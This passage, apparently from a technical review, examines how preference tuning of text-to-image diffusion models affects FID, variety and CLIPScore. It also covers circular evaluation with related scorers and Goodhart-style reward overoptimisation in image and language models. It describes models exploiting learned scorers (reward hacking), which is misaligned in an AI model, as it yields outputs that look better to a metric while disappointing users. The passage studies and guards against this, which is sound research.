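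Choosing a checkpoint by FID guards against gross damage, but a single FID score can't show whether a rejected checkpoint had drifted in style, lost variety or become blurry. Blur is a real possibility with such fast generators. Jia and colleagues cite earlier findings that training them further with the ordinary denoising loss, which Diffusion-DPO also relies on, blurs their images. This blur would raise FID regardless of who or what labelled the pairs.

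### A rise in FID with no scorer involved

*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurements against photographs. The team, a different one from the team that built TIA2, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on fixed pairs, without reinforcement learning or a learned scorer. They took 200,000 prompts from DiffusionDB and randomly deleted 40% to 70% of the words in each. The base model's image for the full prompt became the preferred image, and its image for the shortened prompt became the rejected one.

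They trained four models on these pairs. The first used Diffusion-DPO, and the second used DSPO, a related method that adjusts the model's noise target to reflect the preference. The third used the team's own method, DDSPO, which replaces the random noise in the DPO loss with the base model's noise estimates for the full and damaged prompts. The fourth combined DSPO with those estimates. They then generated 30,000 images from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and measured FID against COCO photographs.

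| Model | FID | Inception Score | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 13.05 | 36.76 | 0.4245 | 0.3150 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 18.02 | 36.64 | 0.4841 | 0.3723 |
| DSPO | 18.28 | 35.87 | 0.4841 | 0.3793 |
| DSPO with stepwise estimates | 17.12 | 37.47 | 0.4978 | 0.3854 |
| DDSPO | 16.39 | 38.10 | 0.5045 | 0.3823 |

FID got worse with every method, while results on both tests of prompt-following, GenEval and T2I-CompBench, improved. These runs had no scorer, so a rise in FID after preference tuning is not proof that a model has overfitted to one.

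Kim and colleagues attribute part of the rise to a mismatch between the training prompts and the test photographs. Many DiffusionDB prompts describe images unlike COCO photographs. The team measured an FID of 64.06 between images made from DiffusionDB prompts and COCO photographs. If tuning made the model's images for COCO captions look a little more like its images for DiffusionDB prompts, FID would rise.

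The explanation is plausible because the movement needn't be large. By the detour rule, an FID of 0.4 between the tuned and base models would raise the distance from photographs from 13.05 to 18.02 if the movement were directly away from them. But the 64.06 shows only that the two kinds of prompt lead to different images, not that the tuned models drifted from one kind towards the other. A direct test would compare each model's images for COCO captions with the base model's images for DiffusionDB prompts. If the explanation is right, tuning should reduce that distance.

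The mismatch alone also can't explain why the methods differ, because all four trained on the same pairs. FID rose by 5.23 with DSPO but by 3.34 with DDSPO, so the loss must matter as well.

The Inception Score is high when an object-recognition network classifies each image confidently and the images together cover many classes. It rose for the two models that used stepwise estimates and barely moved for Diffusion-DPO, so the models probably didn't stop drawing whole classes of object. A shift in the average image more likely caused their higher FID. But the Inception Score wouldn't detect a model that drew the same dog for every dog prompt, and the team didn't measure variety among images for one prompt.

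### Loss of variety in reinforcement learning

Researchers have studied variety mainly in models trained directly on a reward. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) examined how such models gain reward while their images lose variety. Their remedy, annealed importance guidance, works during image generation and does not change the model's weights. Later work has instead tried to preserve variety during training.

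Liu and colleagues report the most detailed measurements. They used reinforcement learning to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with either PickScore or HPSv2 as the reward. Their main baseline is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which generates a group of images for each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO-KL adds a penalty for moving away from the base model.

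Their method, DRIFT, makes three changes to GRPO. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a cluster of similar ones, which leaves out images with extreme scores. It adds noise to the encoded prompt during training. It also gives each image a bonus for differing from the others in its group.

Four of their measures bear on variety:

- **DreamSim variety** is the average squared distance between images for the same prompt, using features from DreamSim, a network fitted to human judgements of visual similarity.
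- **Recall** is the share of the base model's images that have a close neighbour among the tuned model's images.
- **The Vendi score** estimates how many distinct kinds of image a set contains. It is 1 if all the images are identical and equals the number of images if they have nothing in common.
- **FID** here is the distance from the base model's own images.

The Vendi score is based on a table of similarities between every two images. The table's eigenvalues are scaled to shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and the score is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Two equally large groups of identical images, with no similarity between the groups, would give shares of 0.5 and 0.5 and a score of 2.

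The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 100 prompts, with PickScore as the reward. CADS adds noise to the encoded prompt during generation to get more varied images from the base model without any training.

| Model | PickScore, rescaled | DreamSim variety | Vendi | Recall | FID from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.297 | 0.751 | 94.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| CADS | 0.279 | 0.777 | 97.4 | 0.65 | 8.26 |
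| GRPO | 0.703 | 0.414 | 43.7 | 0.22 | 23.71 |
| GRPO-KL | 0.667 | 0.472 | 55.0 | 0.34 | 18.07 |
| DRIFT | 0.939 | 0.627 | 56.5 | 0.34 | 22.14 |

GRPO cut the Vendi score by more than half. It did so on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium too, where the score fell from 81.2 to 36.8 and recall fell to 0.08. The baselines' sample images also lack variety, repeating the same animal breeds, poses and backgrounds. The KL penalty recovered only part of the lost variety.

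The CADS row confirms that images can move further from the base model without losing variety. CADS made the images more varied by both DreamSim and Vendi, yet its FID rose to 8.26 and its recall fell to 0.65. DRIFT's images are also more varied than GRPO-KL's but further from the base model.

The base model's FID of 0.00 and recall of 1.00 show that Liu and colleagues compared its images with themselves. A second batch from the same model, made from different random noise, would have had an FID above zero and a recall below one, because any two finite samples differ. Without that second batch, we can't tell how much of CADS's FID of 8.26 is sampling noise. GRPO's changes are much larger and so harder to attribute to sampling noise, and the DreamSim and Vendi scores don't depend on this comparison.

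DRIFT gained more reward and kept more variety than GRPO, but some of its advantage may come from overfitting to its own variety metric. Its bonus for variety uses DreamSim distances, and its average advantage over the other reinforcement learning methods in this test was 37% on DreamSim variety but only 11% on Vendi. The advantage was 38% on a measure based on CLIP features, but DreamSim is itself partly built on CLIP. Another possible reason for the gap is that the Vendi score seems to pool images across prompts. In an earlier test with 40 images per prompt, the base model scored 79, although a Vendi score can't exceed the number of images in the set. Variety between prompts would then dilute any change within them.

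These losses are probably larger than they would be with fixed pairs. Liu and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning the KL penalty acts only on images that the current model generates, so once the model stops generating a certain kind of picture, the penalty no longer pulls it back. With fixed pairs, the stored images stay in the training loss whatever the model now generates. The runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 also used prompts for just 45 common animals, so training did little to preserve the model's ability to generate anything else.

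### Brighter and whiter images

Variety scores don't show how the average image changes during training. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tracked this change with five statistics: brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness. They trained image models directly on ImageReward, by passing its gradient back through the generation process, and compared the results with the averages for ImageNet photographs. The models generate pictures of a chosen ImageNet category instead of following a written prompt, so they are not text-to-image models.

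They ran the training at strengths of 1, 10 and 40, with strength defined as the inverse of beta. At the lowest strength, structural errors remained, such as a dog with a malformed face. Higher strengths corrected some of these errors but made the images noticeably brighter and whiter. This shift contributes to the first term of the FID formula, and the statistics also show its direction.

The team reduced the drift by changing the starting point. They first trained the model with a reward from a discriminator, a network that learns to separate real photographs from the model's images, and then trained it on ImageReward. For a given amount of drift in any of the five statistics, models that went through the first stage reached higher HPSv2 scores. Beltran-Velez and colleagues infer that ordinary preference training uses one imperfect score both to repair defects and to match taste, and that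 strong pressure to repair defects brings unwanted side effects.

The first stage also shows that variety can fall without any human taste in the reward, so strong optimisation of a learned score seems to be enough to reduce it. The discriminator's reward came entirely from photographs, but at a strength of 20 the models covered less of the range of real images, and at 40 the images collapsed into a narrow set.

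In a further experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the team tuned one copy of the model on ImageReward, then trained a second copy on the first one's images with the ordinary denoising loss. The second copy's ImageReward score levelled off well below the first's. Training on stored images, as with fixed pairs, may therefore pass on less of a scorer's influence than direct reward training does. However, the second copy never saw rejected images, so the result may not hold for DPO.

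### Whether users might want a higher FID

People may prefer images that don't look like average photographs. COCO has many photographs of kitchens, buses and people on skateboards, often in dull light, and someone who asks for a dramatic landscape wants something else. A model that learned to produce what they want would get a higher FID because its images would differ more from COCO's. In the DDSPO experiment, FID rose while the images matched their prompts better, and Otani and colleagues had already found that FID and human raters ranked models differently.

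Less variety can also be an improvement. If a fifth of the base model's portraits have deformed hands, a model that stops drawing deformed hands produces a less varied but better set of images.

But training for better images doesn't always raise FID. When Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained on the discriminator's reward alone, FID fell sharply, from 9.38 to 2.62 for one model, and four preference scorers, including ImageReward and PickScore, rose for all four models. Guidance, a standard setting that strengthens the effect of the requested category, was off for these results, so the images had many defects to fix. With guidance on, the preference scores still rose, but FID also rose slightly for two of the models. Distances measured with three newer feature networks fell for the same two models, which suggests that a small rise in FID can be a quirk of the Inception features.

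The objection is much weaker against the loss of variety under GRPO, because repeating breeds and poses is not a way of avoiding defects. A user who wants one good picture of a dog may not mind the repetition, but a designer choosing among twenty candidates would. Ordinary preference tests can't detect it because raters see only one image from each model.

The human evidence so far doesn't show whether people would accept the rise in FID that tuning brings. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 15 people compared 30 pairs of images and preferred DDSPO in 42.9% of judgements and Diffusion-DPO in 36.0%. But both models were tuned versions of SDXL, and the study didn't compare either with the base model.

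A blind comparison of the base and tuned models on the same prompts would show whether the tuned model's higher FID reflects people's taste or a real loss. Raters would make two kinds of choice. In the first, they would see one image from each model and pick the better one. In the second, they would see eight images from each model for one prompt and pick the set they would rather choose from. About 400 independent judgements of each kind would measure a preference to within 5 percentage points. If raters preferred the tuned model both times, its higher FID would reflect their taste. If they preferred its single images but the base model's sets, the loss of variety would be a real drawback. If they preferred the base model both times, tuning would have made the images worse.

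Researchers could make the result easier to interpret by reporting the two terms of FID separately, and by computing each against both photographs that match the prompts and a fresh batch from the base model. They could also measure variety only among images that raters find acceptable, so that a model wouldn't get a lower variety score for producing fewer bad images.

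## CLIPScore and the choice of an independent judge

The covariance result applies to CLIPScore but not to FID, so whether tuning should raise or lower CLIPScore depends on how CLIPScore varies with the labelling score among images for the same prompt.

### When CLIPScore should fall or rise

The clearest reason for a fall in CLIPScore is a labelling scorer that doesn't take the prompt as input, such as LAION Aesthetic. A scorer that does take the prompt as input can have the same effect if it mainly rewards style, or detail that the prompt doesn't mention. For example, if it gives high scores to dramatic sunsets, the trained model might surround a requested red kite with clouds and glowing water.

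CLIPScore should rise when the scorer gives higher scores to images that match the prompt. It should also rise when the scorer was fine-tuned from CLIP, as PickScore and HPSv2 were. Fine-tuning on human choices starts from the associations between images and text that CLIP has already learned, so images that CLIP rates as a good match for the prompt tend to keep an advantage.

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) measures how closely the scorers agree. For each pair in the held-out parts of Pick-a-Pic, it subtracts the rejected image's score from the preferred image's, then correlates these differences across scorers. Both images in a pair share a prompt, so these are the within-prompt correlations that the covariance result requires.

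| Scorer | Starts from | Correlation with CLIPScore | With VQAScore | With LAION Aesthetic | Picks the human favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 0.425 | 0.417 | 0.108 | 62.66% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 0.602 | 0.406 | 0.007 | 64.76% |
| HPSv2.1 | CLIP | 0.432 | 0.332 | 0.191 | 65.58% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 0.490 | 0.402 | 0.066 | 71.93% |

All four scorers correlate positively with CLIPScore, so training on labels from any of them should raise CLIPScore, at least early in training and on similar images. Training on ImageReward's labels still lowered CLIP similarity in the SD-Turbo run, which raised the ImageReward score much further.

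The network a scorer started from explains only part of its agreement with CLIPScore. HPSv2 is the closest to CLIPScore, but HPSv2.1 is hardly closer than ImageReward, which started from a different network, so the training data must matter too. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-following, describes PickScore as tracking aesthetic appeal far more than fidelity to the prompt, and ImageReward as giving the prompt more weight. The correlations don't support that contrast, since PickScore is slightly closer to CLIPScore than ImageReward is and slightly further from LAION Aesthetic. But LAION Aesthetic picked the human favourite in only 54% of these pairs, so it may be a poor measure of appeal.

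The same team also tested whether such correlations predict the result of tuning. They built a scorer from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained it four times, each time on a different selection of Pick-a-Pic pairs. Three of the selections kept only pairs in which the human favourite scored at least as high as the other image on CLIPScore and VQAScore, and differed in how far the favourite could fall behind on LAION Aesthetic. The team then tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each of the four scorers, using pairs renewed throughout training.

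| Pairs used to train the scorer | Scorer's correlation with Aesthetic | With CLIPScore | Aesthetic after tuning | GenEval after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | – | – | 5.468 | 42.56 |
| All pairs | 0.134 | 0.227 | 5.772 | 45.66 |
| Favourite no worse on Aesthetic | 0.486 | 0.101 | 6.390 | 45.77 |
| Favourite at most 0.5 worse | 0.114 | 0.359 | 5.945 | 48.39 |
| Favourite at most 1 worse | −0.115 | 0.448 | 5.750 | 48.62 |

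Tuning on the two scorers closest to CLIPScore gave the best prompt-following on GenEval, and tuning on the one closest to LAION Aesthetic gave by far the highest Aesthetic score. The sign of a correlation was a less reliable guide, since tuning on the remaining scorer raised Aesthetic by 0.28 even though the two were negatively correlated. The correlations were measured on finished Pick-a-Pic images, but training compared half-denoised images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the scores may covary differently.

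### SPO and DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, compared several tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated five images for each of 3,200 prompts from the HPDv2 benchmark and report these averages:

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIPScore | PickScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
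|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.3532 | 20.92 | 6.22 | 0.224 |
| SPO | 0.3217 | 21.63 | 6.47 | 0.414 |
| DPO, human labels | 0.3584 | 21.30 | 6.29 | 0.407 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on 500 images with high HPSv2 | 0.3415 | 21.55 | 6.65 | 0.755 |
| The same, followed by SPO | 0.3556 | 20.99 | 6.26 | 0.262 |

Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) introduced step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO) in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*. At each denoising step, the model generates four candidates from the same noisy image. A scorer picks the best and worst, the model trains on that pair, and generation continues from a random candidate. The scorer is a copy of PickScore trained further on noisy images, so it is derived from CLIP. CLIPScore nevertheless fell further under SPO than under any other method in the comparison.

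A likely reason is that the two candidates in each pair come from the same noisy image, so they have nearly the same layout and differ only in fine detail. Even with a scorer that measures how well images match the prompt, such pairs can't teach the model which objects to draw. Liang and colleagues intended this because they wanted to improve appearance, and they acknowledge that SPO is of limited help in matching the prompt.

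SPO's results are less worrying on more specific tests of prompt-following than on CLIPScore. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* reports that SPO lowered GenEval on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 42.56 to 40.46, while DPO raised it to 43.79. On T2I-CompBench++, SPO improved three of eight categories and worsened five, mostly by small amounts. On SDXL, Liang and colleagues found that SPO raised GenEval from 53.43 to 55.20, though DPO raised it to 59.58. Their human raters judged that SPO's SDXL images matched the prompts about as well as DPO's. Some of the fall in CLIPScore may therefore come from added detail rather than missing content.

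CLIPScore varies widely between images, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. SPO's drop is about six tenths of that, and DPO's gain is about a tenth. Both changes are probably real, though, because with 3,200 prompts, the choice of prompts would rarely shift an average by more than 0.002.

The methods also differ in ways other than their labels, which is a bigger obstacle to blaming the labels. SPO took its labels from a learned scorer, used 4,000 prompts, and renewed its image pairs throughout training. DPO used human labels on the stored images of Pick-a-Pic v2. Any of these differences could have changed CLIPScore.

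The last two rows of the table make the results even harder to explain simply. Stable Diffusion and CLIP use the same text encoder, and Wu and colleagues think CLIPScore dropped after ordinary fine-tuning because the training moved the model out of alignment with that encoder. But DPO also changed the model, and CLIPScore rose. The way they selected images may explain the drop better. They kept the 500 images in Pick-a-Pic with the highest HPSv2 scores, which favoured prompts and styles that score well overall rather than the better image for each prompt. They also found that CLIPScore rose as they added more images.

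They attribute the rise in the final row to SPO's CLIP-based scorer. That can't be the whole reason, because the large drop in the second row also occurred with this kind of scorer. The other scores in the final row are also close to the untuned model's, which suggests that this run mostly undid the earlier fine-tuning.

CLIPScore can also miss an improvement. The team's own method, Diffusion-DRO, trains on high-scoring images and uses the model's current output as the contrast. When the images were selected by HPSv2 score, CLIPScore barely changed, ending at 0.3521. But in a blind comparison on 60 prompts, most raters preferred Diffusion-DRO to the untuned model for 75% of the prompts.

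### Agreement between related scorers

If a held-out scorer makes the same mistakes as the labelling scorer, a rise in both scores is weak evidence that the images have improved.

Suppose that two scorers are

s₁ = q + c + u₁

s₂ = q + c + u₂

where q is true quality, c is an error that both make, and u₁ and u₂ are separate errors. If all four quantities are independent with a variance of 1, the scorers have a correlation of 0.67. Now let s₁ label the pairs and s₂ evaluate the model. By the covariance result, s₂ rises at a rate of Var(q) + Var(c) = 2, while quality rises at a rate of 1. Half the gain on the held-out scorer is shared error.

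Quality can fall while the held-out score rises. If the shared error c has a variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.2 with q, then s₂ rises at a rate of 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6, while quality changes at a rate of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Adding ten more held-out scorers with the same c would average out their separate errors but not the shared one.

Two scorers can make the same errors because they share a network, training images or annotators' tastes. The table draws on *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) for the CLIP versions, on Yuan and colleagues for HPSv2's data, and on *Arena-T2I Hard* for HPSv3.

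| Scorer | Starts from | Human judgements used in training |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | None beyond the captions |
| LAION Aesthetic | CLIP (ViT-L/14) | Ratings of how attractive images look |
| PickScore | CLIP (ViT-H/14) | Over 500,000 choices by Pick-a-Pic users |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 choices |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that also reads images | About 1 million choices |

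The gap correlations are direct evidence about shared error. Each gap is the score of the image people preferred minus the score of the one they rejected, and the average gap doesn't affect a correlation. The correlation of 0.602 between HPSv2 and CLIPScore therefore measures agreement beyond their shared tendency to favour the image people chose. Some of that agreement may reflect how much better the preferred image was in each pair, and the rest is shared error.

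The scorers made from diffusion models give a rough idea of how much CLIP ancestry adds to a scorer's correlation with CLIPScore. The one made from SDXL had a correlation of 0.390 with VQAScore, about the same as the four preference scorers' average of 0.389, but its correlation with CLIPScore was 0.403, compared with their average of 0.487. This modest difference may understate the effect of ancestry, since the SDXL scorer also contains a text encoder from the CLIP family.

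PickScore is not an independent judge even of a model trained by DPO on Pick-a-Pic's human choices, because both learned from the same group of users. If those users have unusual tastes, the model and PickScore may both reflect them.

Many evaluations still rely on closely related scorers. *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) trains on PickScore and CLIPScore and treats HPSv2.1, ImageReward and UnifiedReward as out-of-domain judges, although HPSv2.1 is also built on CLIP. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) uses PickScore, HPSv2, LAION Aesthetic and ImageReward, the first three of which are built on CLIP. It also uses VisualQuality-R1, which rates visual quality separately from how well the image matches the prompt.

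### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular when the scorer that labelled a model's training data also judges the model's images. A high score then shows that training raised the score, but it isn't evidence that people would like the images more.

In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) report an experiment in which such a score was misleading. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with five methods, all of which used the scores themselves rather than labelled pairs. ReFL reached the highest ImageReward score, 1.290, but human raters placed it fourth. They placed the team's own method first, although it scored only 0.845. LAION Aesthetic, a held-out scorer, did no better at predicting the raters' order, ranking RAFT second when the raters ranked it last. The raters compared each of the other four methods only with the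 team's own, so the order among those four is indirect.

The evaluation in *Curriculum-DPO++* (Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues, 2026) is circular because the main results score each run with the same scorer that labelled its preference pairs. Three scorers label the pairs in separate runs: HPSv2, LAION Aesthetic, and a text measure that compares the prompt with a caption another model writes for the image. The group's original method, Curriculum-DPO, trains first on pairs with a large difference in score and later on closer ones. The new version also increases the number of trainable weights as the pairs get harder.

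The comparison between training methods is fair because each method optimises the same scorer. It can't support the paper's broader conclusion that the images are better in human preference, which is measured here by HPSv2.

The paper includes one useful check. In some runs no scorer labelled the pairs. The preferred image came from the full prompt, and the rejected one from a prompt with part of its encoding blanked out. HPSv2 is a held-out scorer for these runs, so they can serve as a comparison:

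| Stable Diffusion, average HPSv2 | Prompts about animals | DrawBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.2784 | 0.2646 |
| Curriculum-DPO, HPSv2 labels | 0.2856 | 0.2681 |
| Curriculum-DPO, no scorer | 0.2894 | 0.2708 |
| Curriculum-DPO++, HPSv2 labels | 0.3325 | 0.2955 |
| Curriculum-DPO++, no scorer | 0.2947 | 0.2695 |

With the original method, HPSv2's labels raised the HPSv2 score less than the blanked prompts did. The gain from those labels was three times as large with the new version on the animal prompts, and six times as large on DrawBench. Either the new version learned much more of what people like from HPSv2's labels, or it learned to exploit HPSv2. The other evidence can't show which, because it consists of sample images and win rates from the same three scorers. Croitoru and colleagues report no FID, CLIPScore or human comparison.

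Smaller decisions, such as which checkpoint or image to evaluate, can also introduce circularity. Wu and colleagues excluded HPSv2 from their win rates when it had chosen the training images. But they used PickScore on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts to choose the best checkpoint of their fine-tuned baseline, then reported PickScore on the same prompts. The baseline's PickScore is therefore probably a little too high, which makes their own method's lead more convincing.

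### A test of a labelling scorer

A developer who wants to know whether a scorer's labels improve a model could proceed as follows:

1. Change only the labels. Every run should use the same images, starting model, loss, beta and number of updates, with several random seeds. *ToPO* (2026) compares two training methods this way, matching the starting checkpoint, data order, optimiser and 500-update budget over three pairs of runs. This step catches effects of the training setup that would otherwise look like effects of the scorer, as in the comparison of SPO with DPO.

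2. Train one model on random labels. This catches gains that come from the images or from extra training, such as the rise in prompt-following that Karthik and colleagues found on SDXL.

3. Tune one model on each scorer's labels and evaluate every model on every scorer, with average scores as well as win rates. This step catches metric overfitting, and labels that fail to raise even their own scorer's score. The evaluators should include some that measure neither appeal nor prompt-matching. When Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageReward, an index of imbalance in skin tone worsened from 0.567 to 0.659, while detection of the requested objects improved slightly.

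4. Add held-out scorers from another model family and with other annotators. If PickScore labels the pairs, HPSv3 is a better judge than HPSv2. Correlating the scorers' gaps on existing pairs beforehand would show which candidates are nearly duplicates. This step catches errors that related scorers have in common.

5. Check the content of the images with an object detector or with question-based measures such as DSG, which *CARINOX* (2025) groups with VQAScore. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an object detector and VQAScore, among other measures, to follow what happens during training. These checks catch missing objects, wrong counts and swapped colours.

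6. Run a blind human comparison that includes the untuned and random-label models. This catches mistakes that all the automatic measures make.

The fifth step can reveal serious damage that does not show up in preference scores. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* reports a run that tuned SDXL with a scorer built from Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the two models compress images differently. HPSv2, HPSv2.1 and LAION Aesthetic scores all rose slightly, but GenEval fell from 49.40 to 40.85.

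*D2PO* (2026), a study of faster image generation, is a good example to follow for the human comparison. Every method started from the same random noise, and raters judged prompt-matching, visual quality and overall preference separately, without seeing method names. Separate questions matter because a model can produce more appealing images that match the prompt less well, and a single question would hide this. But the study used only 30 prompts. Even with the 60 prompts that Wu and colleagues used, the margin of error around an even result is about 13 percentage points, so their method's 57% against a DPO model could be chance. More raters per prompt wouldn't fix this, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of prompts.

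Raters may also notice a fault that no scorer measures. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some scorers encourage models to add garbled text that nobody requested. Its team detects such text with a language model that can read images. A gradual drift towards photorealism is hard to recognise in one image, so the detector compares the tuned model's output with the frozen base model's for the same prompt. It judges each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever image comes first.

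## Goodhart's law and what longer training does

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, though the wording goes back to Keith Hoskin in 1996. A learned scorer becomes a target when its labels determine what an image model learns. The law doesn't specify whether pursuing the measure does harm or only gains less than expected, and the difference affects how long a developer should train.

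### Four ways a measure can fail

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses four categories of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2018. The image cases in the table are illustrations, and some come from experiments described above.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Image case | Can fixed pairs produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is true quality plus noise, so high scores owe something to luck | The best-scoring of 16 images is partly the one the scorer overrated most | Yes, whenever the scorer makes errors |
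| Extremal | A relation that holds for ordinary cases fails for unusual ones | Stronger colour improves a dull picture and spoils a vivid one | Yes, if training carries the model beyond the stored images |
| Causal | The score tracks something that accompanies quality without producing it | Better generators happen to make brighter images, so the scorer rewards brightness itself | Yes |
| Adversarial | An agent deliberately manipulates the measure | Someone plants images with a pattern that the scorer overrates in a public dataset | Only if someone tampers with the images or the scorer |

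Regressional failure is the mildest. If quality q and the scorer's error e are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of an image with score s is

E[q | s] = E[q] + (s − E[s]) · Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e))

If true quality and scorer error have equal variances, an image that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better. Quality still rises with the score, so if true quality falls during a run, the cause must be either the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier or another kind of failure.

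Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial failure in their experiments because their models were too weak to plan it. The same reasoning applies to the image models here. An image model tuned on fixed pairs also never queries the scorer, so it cannot probe it for weaknesses.

### The curves for language models

Measuring over-optimisation requires a measure of true quality, but human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of text responses, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred, just as a labelling scorer does with images. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a language model against each one and tracked the gold score.

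They tried two methods. Best-of-n selection generates n responses and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the small model and its training data, and this β is unrelated to the beta in DPO. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

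For best-of-n, the divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The team chose its best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and the formula still held when tested up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the starting point.

Gao and colleagues interpret α as reflecting regressional failure and β as mostly reflecting extremal failure. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the gold score could rise further before it started to fall. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

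Their formula also gives an estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose that a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on new judgements before each one. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain, βd log k, comes from correcting the reward model on the kind of outputs the language model now produces. Jiang and colleagues renewed the image pairs with SD-Turbo but kept the same scorer, which does not correct the scorer's errors.

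### A worked example with too much gloss

A small calculation produces the same kind of curve. Let g stand for how glossy an image looks, and suppose that the scorer simply rewards gloss, while people like gloss only up to a point:

s = g

v = g − 0.25g²

The true value v of a single image is highest at g = 2. Under the base model, g is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Training moves the mean to λ and leaves the variance at 1, so the average of g² is λ² + 1 and the average true value is λ − 0.25(λ² + 1).

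| λ | Average score | Average true value | Share of random pairs the scorer labels wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 8% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 92% |
| 4 | 4 | −0.25 | 99.8% |

True value rises from −0.25 at λ = 0 to 0.75 at λ = 2, then falls back to −0.25 at λ = 4, while the score keeps rising. True value starts to fall when the covariance between s and v, 1 − 0.5λ, changes sign.

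The KL divergence from the base model is λ²/2, so λ = √2 · d. Substituting this into the gain in true value, λ − 0.25λ², gives d(1.41 − 0.5d), which is the best-of-n formula with α = 1.41 and β = 0.5. So a true value that bends downwards is enough to produce the curve, even if the scorer has no random error.

The last column shows why an accuracy test on the base model's images wouldn't reveal the problem. The scorer orders two images wrongly only when their gloss adds up to more than 4, which almost never happens among those images, so a developer who checked it on them would find it 99.8% accurate. New human labels on images from the tuned model would prevent the overshoot, but human labels on the base model's images would not, because they would be nearly the same as the scorer's.

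### DPO can over-optimise too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't query a reward model during training. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC), each at seven values of beta. They then had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with the ones in the dataset.

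With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the tuned model moved further from the reference model. When beta was small, leaving the model freer to move, the best results usually came only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. IPO was the most resistant to this decline, and the largest model trained with it declined little or not at all.

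The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But their best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

The team found little or no relation between a model's DPO loss and the quality of its summaries. The model's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs didn't help either, so a developer watching only the training statistics would miss the peak in quality.

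The preferences in this dataset came from people, so errors in a learned scorer can't explain the declines. Rafailov and colleagues attribute them to how little a set of pairs constrains the model. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data, and the probability of the sequences in the pair fell.

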